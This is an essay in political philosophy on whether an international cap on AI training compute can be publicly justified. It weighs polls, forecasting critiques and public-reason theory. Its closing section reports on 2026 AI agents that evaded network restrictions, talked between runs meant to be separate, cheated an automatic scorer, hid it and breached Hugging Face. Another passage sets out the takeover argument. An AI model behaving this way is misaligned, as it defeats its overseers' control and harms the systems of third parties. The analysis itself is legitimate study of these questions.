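| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September | The risk is at least "significant" | 37% |
| The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September | The risk is at least "moderate" | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

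The two middle rows describe the same people on the same days. Whether a majority of Americans takes the risk seriously depends on whether "moderate" counts as serious, and the word isn't tied to a specific probability. A respondent who thinks the chance is 3% could reasonably choose "moderate" or "very small".

News may explain some of the difference between June and September. Days before Politico's poll, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive had called for a slowdown. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also appeared in a week of such warnings. But the polls in the table differ in wording as well as date, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of timing from that of wording. If a ban were justified whenever a majority felt worried, it could gain and lose its justification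 within a week without any change in the evidence.

The answers a poll offers matter for policy questions too. Given a choice in Politico's poll between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing for the sake of the benefits, Americans preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported from its own September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Neither result amounts to support for a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

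Polls record what people believe but usually not why. Jain's survey of 3,008 registered voters shows that people can think extinction likely without treating AI as a top issue. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. This means that around one in fourteen of those who expect extinction named AI, about the same rate as among voters in general. The rest may feel powerless, or they may have answered a strange question lightly, and the ban's proponents would need to know which.

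Interviews reveal more about people's reasons than surveys do. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. When asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose, and Gallup replaced the question with separate ones about each feeling. One South African was proud of ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, but he worried about jobs in his country and feared that AI would kill us because it knows our weaknesses and our personal information. His reason for that fear differs somewhat from the treaty drafters' argument, which concerns systems that pursue their own aims, but a survey would record him and the drafters as holding the same belief.

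Pollsters can also learn about people's reasons by varying the scenario. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report on a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs accompanied the losses. A convergence theorist can welcome such supporters, but their reasons support rules about employment, and the coalition would have to ask them separately whether they also support a cap on computation.

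Even a perfect poll would only show how many people hold each view. The coalition would still owe a sufficient reason to the reasonable people among the 22% of Americans who see little or no risk, however large the majority against them.

### When a government and its public disagree

Polls can still show that a government is wrong about its own people. President Trump has called the danger a hoax, but 60% of those who voted for him in 2024 see at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast and have little confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). So the president can't credibly tell other countries that Americans as a whole think the danger is imaginary.

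On Rawls's view, the elected administration still speaks for Americans until they elect another. On the cosmopolitan view, the proponents of a ban may address Americans directly by publishing evidence and answering objections. That seems right, and it is compatible with Rawls, since persuading foreigners does not coerce them. Enforcing a ban against their elected government because of a poll would be coercive. The government could also point out that opinion has become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among American liberals since 2023 but has barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, although both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress.

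A government may also accept a risk that its public ignores. Suppose the third country is one of the 25 where most people who know of AI expect it to improve their lives, and its government signs the treaty anyway. Governments often sign agreements on matters that few citizens follow, such as bank capital rules, and for Rawls the signature would bind the country if its institutions were in order. But ignoring a risk differs from rejecting it. Gault's figures imply that in the median country Gallup surveyed, about a fifth of people did not know that AI tools exist, so they have no objection to the ban, but nobody has given them a reason for it.

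By Gaus's moderate standard, the government cannot assume that these people would agree with it after some reflection, since well-informed people end up on both sides. Buchanan and Keohane's demand for information suggests that the government should publish the risk assessment before ratification and let opponents challenge it. Doing so also serves the government's own interests, because if voters never understood why it signed, a successor can withdraw without losing much support.

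Authoritarian states are the hardest case. A society that gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions is not a decent people on Rawls's account, even if it respects their human rights, so its ruler cannot reject the ban on their behalf. It is also hard to find out what the members themselves think. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick found that over 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did when the survey method hid individual answers. People might speak more freely about AI than about the Party, but probably not once the leadership had taken a firm public position on it.

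This problem exists within the coalition, because over a billion people in China would live under a cap they had no vote on. It also affects how outsiders see the coalition. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

In principle, the coalition can justify the ban to residents of an authoritarian state who cannot speak freely, because justification doesn't depend on actual consent. It could consult emigrants and scientists abroad and make its best guess about the residents' views. But Canadians can tell the coalition when it has misjudged theirs. Even if it offers both populations the same reasons, it should therefore be less confident that it has justified the ban to the residents of the authoritarian state, who cannot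 correct it.

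## The case that contested estimates cannot justify coercive rules

The third country's minister could refuse the ban without taking any view on whether AI will kill people. The minister could say only that nobody can back up the coalition's number, and that a state has no right to coerce people with a number it can't back up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They were writing about governments and their own citizens, but their argument applies just as well to the cap on training runs:

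1. A state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain that probability to the public.
3. A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, with a reliable model, or with personal judgement backed by a good track record, and in no other way.
4. No past case is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
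5. Nobody has a reliable model of it.
6. No track record can show that a forecaster is good at predicting it.
7. Estimates of extinction risk therefore cannot justify costly restrictions on freedom, such as limits on AI development.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate may vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. Forecasters have tried comparing human extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a newer version of the argument, adds, drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek, that a forecaster who calls the number only a degree of personal belief still has to decide what kind of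 event AI-caused extinction is, and each answer suggests a different number.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, even though nobody has recorded one, because they have a model. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Technology and politics don't follow physical laws of this kind. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their estimates don't cover whether people would lose control of such AI.

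That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, some participants imagined AI talking operators into handing over critical systems, while others imagined it accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to trust such guesses more than anyone else's.

### Two forecasters with almost the same record

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why the trust superforecasters have earned to some degree on other questions doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe. Forecasters F and G each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, G's forecast is ten thousand times too high.

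The two forecasters' records would barely differ. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. When the one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, F scores almost exactly 0 and G scores 0.0001. When both correctly forecast a 30% chance, each scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. That difference of 0.4 is due to luck alone and is four thousand times G's penalty. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%.

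F and G also predict different events, so chance affects their scores differently. An evaluator would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would score better. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, the evaluator would need about a hundred million. That score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rates an event at 0% and then sees it happen, so a forecaster who is unsure which of several low numbers is right does best to report one of the higher ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

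This goes too far, because those huge figures come from comparing overall scores on questions that are mostly not about rare events. An evaluator could instead collect the events that G rated at 1% and count how many happened. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five in a thousand would occur, rather than the ten expected if 1% were accurate. A few thousand such questions would probably reveal G's error. There are better reasons than the trillion forecasts to distrust track records here. A forecaster who passed this test on elections and bridge failures might still be very bad at forecasting AI extinction, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

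### What Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a long essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. It repeats the principle about controversial beliefs and contrasts licences for AI models, which restrict freedom, with funding for defences, which does not. In September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) restated their view that harm arises when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. It argues that institutions therefore have many chances to step in, and that they should build resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". A cap on training runs acts only on development, so it relies on prediction instead of building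 resilience.

The journalist Derek Thompson took up their thesis in Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and came out in favour of strong government restrictions on AI. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept there that precaution is sometimes warranted, but name three features that make a measure "extraordinary" and raise the bar for justifying it:

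- It restricts an activity because of harm that people only anticipate.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government.

The ban on large training runs clearly has the first feature. Whether it has the second depends on which danger one fears. If the danger is a terrorist misusing a model, the ban burdens a company for someone else's crime. The treaty's drafters mainly fear the system itself, and in that case the company that trains it would be responsible. As for the third feature, coalition members could ratify the treaty in the ordinary way, but the third country's legislature would have no say.

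Kapoor and Narayanan also cite as a warning the United States' past restrictions on exporting encryption software, which the government imposed because criminals might use it. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows the harm a mistaken precaution can do, though in this case the government could reverse it.

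### Whether factual claims need public justification

The principle about controversial beliefs covers factual beliefs as well as moral ones. As described earlier, Bellolio holds that facts matter enough, and are hard enough to settle, to need public justification. One of his arguments is that facts and values often can't be separated. For example, opponents and supporters of abortion may both care about life and autonomy but disagree about whether a fetus is a person. On climate change, people tend to accept the facts that fit their political identity, and those who reject the consensus most strongly may be better informed than average. This argument fits the AI dispute only partly, because the two sides share most of the relevant values.

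Bellolio's argument about facts that determine whether the state uses coercion applies more directly. He uses a case from the philosopher Klemens Kappel, in which two people want the same things and oppose each other's policies only because they disagree about one fact. A government that justified only its values to them would be justifying what they already agree on. Bellolio also points to the pandemic, when leaders said they were following the science while also deciding how to weigh a ninety-year-old's life against a year of children's schooling.

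Bellolio argues that experts cannot settle factual disputes because citizens trust different experts. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks conservatives who reject climate science reason no worse than liberals who accept it, because each group defers to people it takes to be knowledgeable and well-meaning. He thinks the liberals are luckier in whom they trust. Deferring to experts is even harder on the risk of extinction from AI, because the experts disagree among themselves.

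These arguments support the principle, but it is unclear which rules it covers. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason Liberalism and the Certification of Scientific Claims*, points out that Rawls required public justification only for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. Within one country, a limit on computation might count as ordinary regulation and so be exempt. The coalition's ban is harder to see that way, since the coalition would be deciding for another people which technologies they may build.

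The principle may also forbid too much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, observes in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust and entrenching discrimination. Nobody has a precise model of those harms either, and reasonable people dispute them. Forecasts of nuclear war are also contested, yet few people conclude that states may not restrict enriched uranium. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one.

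Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that low-stakes measures need not satisfy every reasonable person, so the standard of justification rises with the burden a rule imposes. But if the standard can vary, a proponent of coercive rules will ask why it shouldn't also fall when having no rule would do great harm, and nothing in Narayanan and Kapoor's principle excludes that.

### When rejecting a factual claim is unreasonable

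The principle protects only beliefs that reasonable people hold. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon excludes climate denial because, in her view, nobody can reasonably deny that the planet warmed over the past century or that humans caused it. Bellolio is more lenient, arguing that many deniers are sincere and believe the science is on their side, so the state still owes them a justification, though it need not adopt their views as policy.

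The political theorist Andrew Reid offers a test that falls between these positions. As Tyndal explains it, a scientific claim counts as settled for public purposes only if experts agree on it and all reasonable citizens have reason to defer to them. Citizens can judge this without doing the science, by looking at the experts' credentials, how the experts reached agreement, and whether scientists answer questions and objections. Tyndal warns theorists not to create agreement artificially by declaring every dissenter unreasonable.

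The claim that humans are warming the climate easily passes this test, but the claim that AI will probably cause a catastrophe fails at the first step because AI researchers disagree so widely about it. Doubting the AI claim is therefore unlike denying climate change, even if McKinnon is right about climate denial.

Sinha (2026) gives an example of such doubt in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. Writing in September, after a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation had revived talk of extinction, Sinha argued that both the panic over rogue minds and the utopian promises rest on misleading metaphors that distort policy. A proponent of the treaty can answer that its drafters reason about what AI systems do, which requires no metaphor of a mind. The two sides can continue the argument from there, which they can't do when one side calls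 the risk a hoax.

Narrower claims could still become settled. Cosmos Institute distinguishes the "ultimate" estimate, the chance of extinction, from "proximate" findings, such as the conditions under which today's models deceive people in laboratory tests. If independent laboratories kept reproducing such a finding, a minister who denied it would start to resemble a climate denier, but one who accepted it and doubted only that it predicts extinction would not.

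### Whether the numbers are worthless

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus at the time, defends forecasting against the 2024 essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She says that people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently, and that numbers let them compare expectations. In one example, a sceptic puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. They agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would increase their concern. The sceptic would move to one in a thousand and the worrier only to 10.2%, because the sceptic had thought such an attack 1% likely and the worrier 80%.

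The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, after which the risk would be one in a thousand, already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The slip supports Hickman's point, since nobody would have noticed it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" each time. But consistency is a weak test, because beliefs can be consistent and still unfounded, such as beliefs about an alien invasion.

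Hickman uses the invasion of Ukraine as evidence that forecasts can beat commentary. In mid-December 2021 the Metaculus community put the chance of a Russian invasion before 2023 at 34%. By late January it was 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that forecasting works for geopolitics, where questions resolve soon and forecasters learn from the answers. Hickman also says the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less than finding the warning signs of a catastrophe. The two sides are close on this point, because Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones.

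In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single probability with several numbers. Suppose we have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But we know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only the two blank sides are ruled out, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility represents our ignorance.

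An expert on AI risk would likewise divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out altogether. Lohn applies this to the two groups in the 2023 collaboration, whose estimates at the start were about 250 times apart. They could in principle have held exactly the same Belief:

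| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

On these figures, the groups would agree that very little evidence points to catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence counts against it. Nobody asked the groups about this, and Lohn infers from their stated reasons that they probably differed in Belief as well. But the example shows that a minister could take "25%" to come from someone who knows a lot and sees a one-in-four danger, or from someone who knows almost nothing.

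The method has its own problems. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, their combined Belief can come out at 3% or 32%, depending on the rule for combining them and on whether the analyst counts the remainder as ignorance or as evidence of safety. Lohn concedes that officials should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities. The numbers don't supply the past cases or the model that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for, but they let the coalition make a more modest claim, that catastrophe is plausible and nobody has ruled it out. The third country might well accept that claim, which would leave open whether plausibility is enough to justify coercive rules.

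### Acting on a credible possibility

The precautionary reply is that a credible possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a coercive rule if the harm would be irreversible and the burden of the rule is bearable. The coalition would then not have to show that the risk is 10% rather than 0.4%.

AI Futures Project supports this with an example from March 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen had described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" distrusted such models and noted that the world usually changes slowly. The base-raters, who turned out to be wrong, sounded much like the sceptics of the 2023 collaboration. AI Futures Project objects to the assumption that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were certain of safety. It anticipates the complaint that it chose a scare that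 came true over one that didn't, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that governments use expert judgement, a comparison of risks and benefits, and common sense.

The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too heavily does very little harm compared with regulating it too lightly. If the technology is so valuable, a society that stopped developing it would be unlikely to hold off for an extremely long time. The thought is that people can undo a mistaken halt but not extinction.

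Taken by itself, this reasoning would justify rules against any disaster someone can imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward would be infinite. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero outweighs every ordinary consideration, and governments should prepare for an alien invasion. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. Someone could imagine that humanity will fail to stop a future plague without advanced AI, and that possibility would count against the ban.

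So the word "credible" has to exclude some predicted disasters. It is reasonable to require that proponents describe how the disaster would happen, that observers could find evidence for or against at least some of the steps, and that some of this evidence already exists. The coronavirus met this requirement in March 2020, since people could count cases of a real virus and there had been pandemics before. Alien invasion fails it, and AI catastrophe falls in between, because researchers have observed deception in laboratory tests but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

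*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a more disciplined way to imagine disasters. It starts from a more pessimistic view than Narayanan and Kapoor's, that nobody can even list the possible outcomes of frontier AI, let alone assign them probabilities. It would therefore have participants write detailed catastrophe scenarios and analysts then estimate losses and probabilities for each. The third country rejects such estimates, but a written scenario at least gives the minister specific steps to dispute.

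A sceptic commenting on *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on an online forum, objected that there would be no way out of a ban, because nobody can study the safety of technology that doesn't exist. If a precautionary ban is justified by ignorance and prevents the research that would reduce that ignorance, the justification would always remain. This counts against Grace's confidence that a halt would be temporary. The objection is weaker against a cap that allows research on existing models, since that research could still reduce some of the ignorance.

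### Whether low estimates survive

The objection that nobody has grounds for putting the risk at 10% applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%. One reader of the 2024 essay made this point in the comments, arguing that anyone who thinks the risk is unknowable should want policies that help if it turns out to be high as well as policies that do no harm if it is negligible. Cosmos Institute is more even-handed here than Narayanan and Kapoor, because it also faults the investor Marc Andreessen for putting the risk at 0%, since nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never been tested.

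Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that the burden of evidence is asymmetric. People who want to restrict freedom rely on high estimates, so they have to justify them, while someone who proposes no restriction doesn't need an estimate. This argument is right but limited. The engineers in the third country don't have to prove their model is harmless before they may ask the coalition for its reasons.

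But this reply is open only to those who make no claim of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, also made without past cases, a precise model or a track record, and to count against the ban it needs as much support as the coalition's estimate does. Their main reason is that a ban relies on a single chokepoint and would fail badly if someone found a cheaper way to train models. But they found reasons of this kind insufficient when proponents gave them. A president who calls the danger a hoax is in a worse position, having claimed certainty and offered no reasons. Whether such a government may refuse the coalition's rule is a separate question from what it owes the people it leaves exposed.

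### Rules that don't rest on a number

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument succeeds against a rule whose only support is an estimate. If the coalition defended its cap by pointing out that the average AI researcher puts the risk at 16%, or by multiplying 16%, or 0.12%, by eight billion lives, the third country could fairly reject it.

Even a sound estimate of the overall risk wouldn't show how much the cap would reduce it. Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the outcome, whereas most forecasts don't specify what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. The coalition would have to show that the cap would make catastrophe less likely, and by enough to justify the burdens it imposes.

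Many measures do not depend on an agreed probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. They list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as points both sides agree on, and they favour screening synthetic biology orders, which helps against bioweapons whether or not AI played a part in making them. Governments also prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. Cosmos Institute says institutions in that position fund several approaches at once, start with cheap and reversible measures, and set thresholds for harms they can observe. A rule that took effect when tests found a specified dangerous capability would rest on results the third country could check for itself, although the coalition would still have to explain why it chose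 that threshold.

The cap of 10²⁴ operations is a harder case, because it would apply before any such test. Its drafters can still defend it without a probability. They can set out their reasons for thinking superintelligence would escape control, and treat any percentage as a rough summary of how convincing they find those reasons. The minister would then have to answer the reasons, not just object that the number has no basis.

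## Whether theoretical arguments for AI catastrophe are accessible public reasons

The drafters' reasons for thinking superintelligence would escape control are largely theoretical, and many informed people reject them. Whether such reasons can help justify the cap to the third country depends on what makes a reason public.

### Three tests for a public reason

The philosopher Kevin Vallier distinguishes a reason, meaning a consideration for or against a law, from the evaluative standards people use to judge whether someone is justified in holding it. These standards include moral principles, general beliefs about the world, and rules for gathering evidence and drawing conclusions. As Gabriele Badano and Matteo Bonotti explain in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, Vallier uses the distinction to define three tests for a reason that some person A offers:

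- Shareability: everyone regards the reason as justified for every member of the public.
- Accessibility: everyone regards the reason as justified for A, by standards they all share.
- Intelligibility: everyone regards the reason as justified for A, by A's own standards.

"Justified" here requires only that A avoid gross errors, such as ignoring a counterexample or mistaking a sufficient condition for a necessary one. All three tests also idealise people moderately, as Gaus does.

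Suppose a coastal town is voting on a sea wall. One resident supports it because a particular climate model predicts that the sea will rise by a metre this century. Another opposes it because God promised Noah never to flood the earth again. Shareability excludes the promise, and it also excludes the forecast, because some careful residents trust a different climate model and would not adopt the forecast as their own reason. Accessibility admits only the forecast, because the residents all accept scientific methods and can see that the modellers made no gross error in using them, but not all of them accept scripture as evidence. Intelligibility admits both reasons, because the two residents each reason competently by their own standards.

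Shareability and accessibility are consensus views, and intelligibility is a convergence view. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe fails shareability because well-informed people, such as the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, don't accept it. It passes intelligibility because even its critics can see why it convinces people who hold certain assumptions. But the minister's objections, even religious ones, would also pass intelligibility and could defeat the cap. Accessibility is the only one of the three tests whose result is still open.

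Badano and Bonotti also defend the accessibility test. They think requiring shareable reasons would leave almost no reasons for any law, because careful people disagree about nearly everything. In their view, intelligibility shows only that a person's reasons are private.

### Where a shared standard applies

Vallier objects that accessibility admits far more than its defenders want. Natural theology tries to establish truths about God by reason alone. Anselm's ontological argument, for example, tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God. It relies on analysing concepts, which philosophers of every persuasion do, and reasonable people who think it fails may still agree that they can't dismiss it immediately, so it is accessible by Vallier's definition. Many consensus theorists favour accessibility because they expect it to keep religious doctrine out of lawmaking. If Vallier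 is right, it can't, and they might as well settle for intelligibility.

Badano and Bonotti reply that people can share a standard and still disagree about where it applies. Kant analysed concepts but denied that doing so could prove God's existence. Many agnostics likewise think God's existence lies beyond rational inquiry. Badano and Bonotti therefore count a reason as accessible only if people also agree that the standard suits the subject, a condition natural theology doesn't meet.

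Their test case is science, and they take its standards from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists look for theories that are accurate, consistent, broad, simple and fruitful. Scientists weigh these qualities differently and so reach different conclusions. But almost everyone, including most religious believers, agrees that these are good qualities in a theory about the natural or social world. Creationists usually grant that the evidence for evolution has some weight but hold that scripture outweighs it. Accessibility therefore admits much controversial science that shareability would exclude.

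The added condition could exclude the argument for AI catastrophe, because the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration distrusted long theoretical arguments. Their position resembles Kant's in that they accepted careful reasoning in general but objected to relying on it here. But a Kantian thinks no evidence could ever bear on God's existence, whereas the sceptics named test results that would make them worry more. They accept that people can study the future of AI and object to one way of doing it.

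A dispute in medicine that Badano and Bonotti discuss is a closer comparison. Some researchers think that knowing how a drug acts in the body is evidence that it works, while others trust only randomised trials. An account of how AI would escape control is like a known mechanism without a trial. Badano and Bonotti hold that both camps offer accessible reasons because both apply Kuhn's standards, though in different ways. By the same logic, the theoretical argument about AI would be accessible too.

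### Consensus science and hedged claims

Some followers of Rawls would exclude the argument more directly. They have turned his remark about uncontroversial science into a rule that public reason includes all the scientific claims on which scientists agree, and no others. Since scientists do not agree on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, under this rule the coalition could not argue that it probably will, nor could the minister argue that it won't.

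Ward and Creel, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, argue that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists disagreed about whether masks and school closures worked, but governments could legitimately act on the best evidence they had. The tobacco industry paid researchers to confuse the evidence on lung cancer, and requiring agreement rewards such tactics. Agreement can also come too early, as when a manufacturer funds most of the research on a profitable drug. AI research may have both problems, since many of its experts work for companies that sell AI. Badano and Bonotti add that requiring agreement would admit very little, because even climate scientists disagree about how fast the climate will change and what countermeasures can achieve.

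Ward and Creel propose a version of accessibility instead of agreement. On their view, a scientific claim can serve in public justification if shared standards support it. They think Kuhn's five qualities are too general to show whether a claim has this support, and that the standards that matter are more specific, such as the rule that researchers should study a random sample to draw conclusions about a population.

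Ward and Creel give the example of a drug that helps rats with a version of Parkinson's disease. Some researchers would conclude that the drug slows Parkinson's. Others would refuse because nobody knows how it works, or because they don't accept conclusions about people from experiments on rats. Both positions are reasonable, so no shared standard supports the claim. But all the researchers could accept that the drug slows the disease in rats by four to six weeks. They could also accept that it slows the disease in people, assuming people respond as rats do. Ward and Creel call such qualifications hedges, and recommend them because they turn inaccessible claims into accessible ones.

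The two accounts therefore disagree about arguments from mechanisms. Badano and Bonotti would allow the unqualified claim into public debate, because the researchers in the example all share the standards of science. Ward and Creel would allow only the hedged versions. Their stricter test seems better suited to a coercive rule, because Kuhn's qualities are so general that two careful forecasters who put the risk at 0.1% and 25% could both meet them. The coalition would therefore gain little by showing that its argument meets them too.

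Hedging can go too far. The statement that AI might cause human extinction is nearly impossible to deny, but it supports no particular policy. Ward and Creel make the same complaint about forecasts so cautious that they range from a 5°C fall in average temperature to a 15°C rise. Hedging also leaves officials to settle the open questions, such as whether people respond as rats do. Ward and Creel answer that officials can postpone a decision or put it to a vote, but the people of the third country have no vote in the coalition.

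### The argument and its audience

The standard argument for catastrophe has four premises:

1. AI systems will pursue goals autonomously.
2. Developers will not reliably give them the right goals.
3. These systems will be capable enough to gain power over people.
4. The result will be disastrous and permanent.

A capable system with the wrong goals might still not seek power. Proponents respond with instrumental convergence, the idea that power, like survival, would help with almost any goal.

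Two people can reach very different conclusions without either making a gross error, because their differences over each premise multiply. If one person gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If the other gives each premise 30%, it is about 0.8%.

The minister might object that ordinary residents can't assess the premises because they can't follow research on machine learning. Badano and Bonotti answer this objection for science in general. Every complex society divides up intellectual work, and few people have time to master climate science. A reason is still accessible "in principle" (Christopher Eberle's phrase) if a person of normal ability could have learned enough to check it. That person would need to follow what the experts do, but not to do original research. The argument about AI meets this requirement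 more easily than most science, since its premises fit into four short sentences.

Difficulty is therefore not the main problem, but the same reply doesn't extend to unavailable information. Badano and Bonotti agree with Vallier that we can credit idealised people only with information they could have obtained, so we can't assume that Newton had reasons based on Einstein's physics. Nor can we assume that the minister would know how a superintelligence behaves, even after studying everything published about machine learning, because nobody knows this yet.

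The argument may also persuade people mainly within one community. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that effective altruists and AI safety researchers have absorbed the idea of instrumental convergence so thoroughly that it shapes their predictions of an AI takeover without their noticing. Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, considers the idea too vaguely defined to yield clear predictions and places it among sweeping forecasts made before there was any evidence, few of which have come true. On this view, the argument depends on picturing AI as single-mindedly optimising for a goal, so an outsider who pictures a chatbot will find it unconvincing.

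An argument that is popular mainly within one group can still rest on standards that outsiders share. Evolutionary biology convinces biologists more than other people, but its evidence includes fossils that outsiders can examine. An argument's popularity within a group is a serious worry only if the argument needs an assumption that outsiders have no shared way of checking. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent their careers on neural networks, came to share the concern about AI catastrophe, which is some evidence that one doesn't have to start inside the community to be convinced. But the same unchecked assumption could have persuaded them. Observing whether AI systems pursue a goal by means that nobody intended would be more useful.

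### The breach of Hugging Face

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes large-scale misbehaviour by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity problems between May and July 2026. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated on the evaluation and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

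The research groups METR and Redwood Research later analysed the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to METR and Redwood, the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers. Early commentators, including Küsters in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, had thought the agents wanted the answers to the test.

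OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI discovered that the agents were responsible. Hugging Face told The Record that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models.

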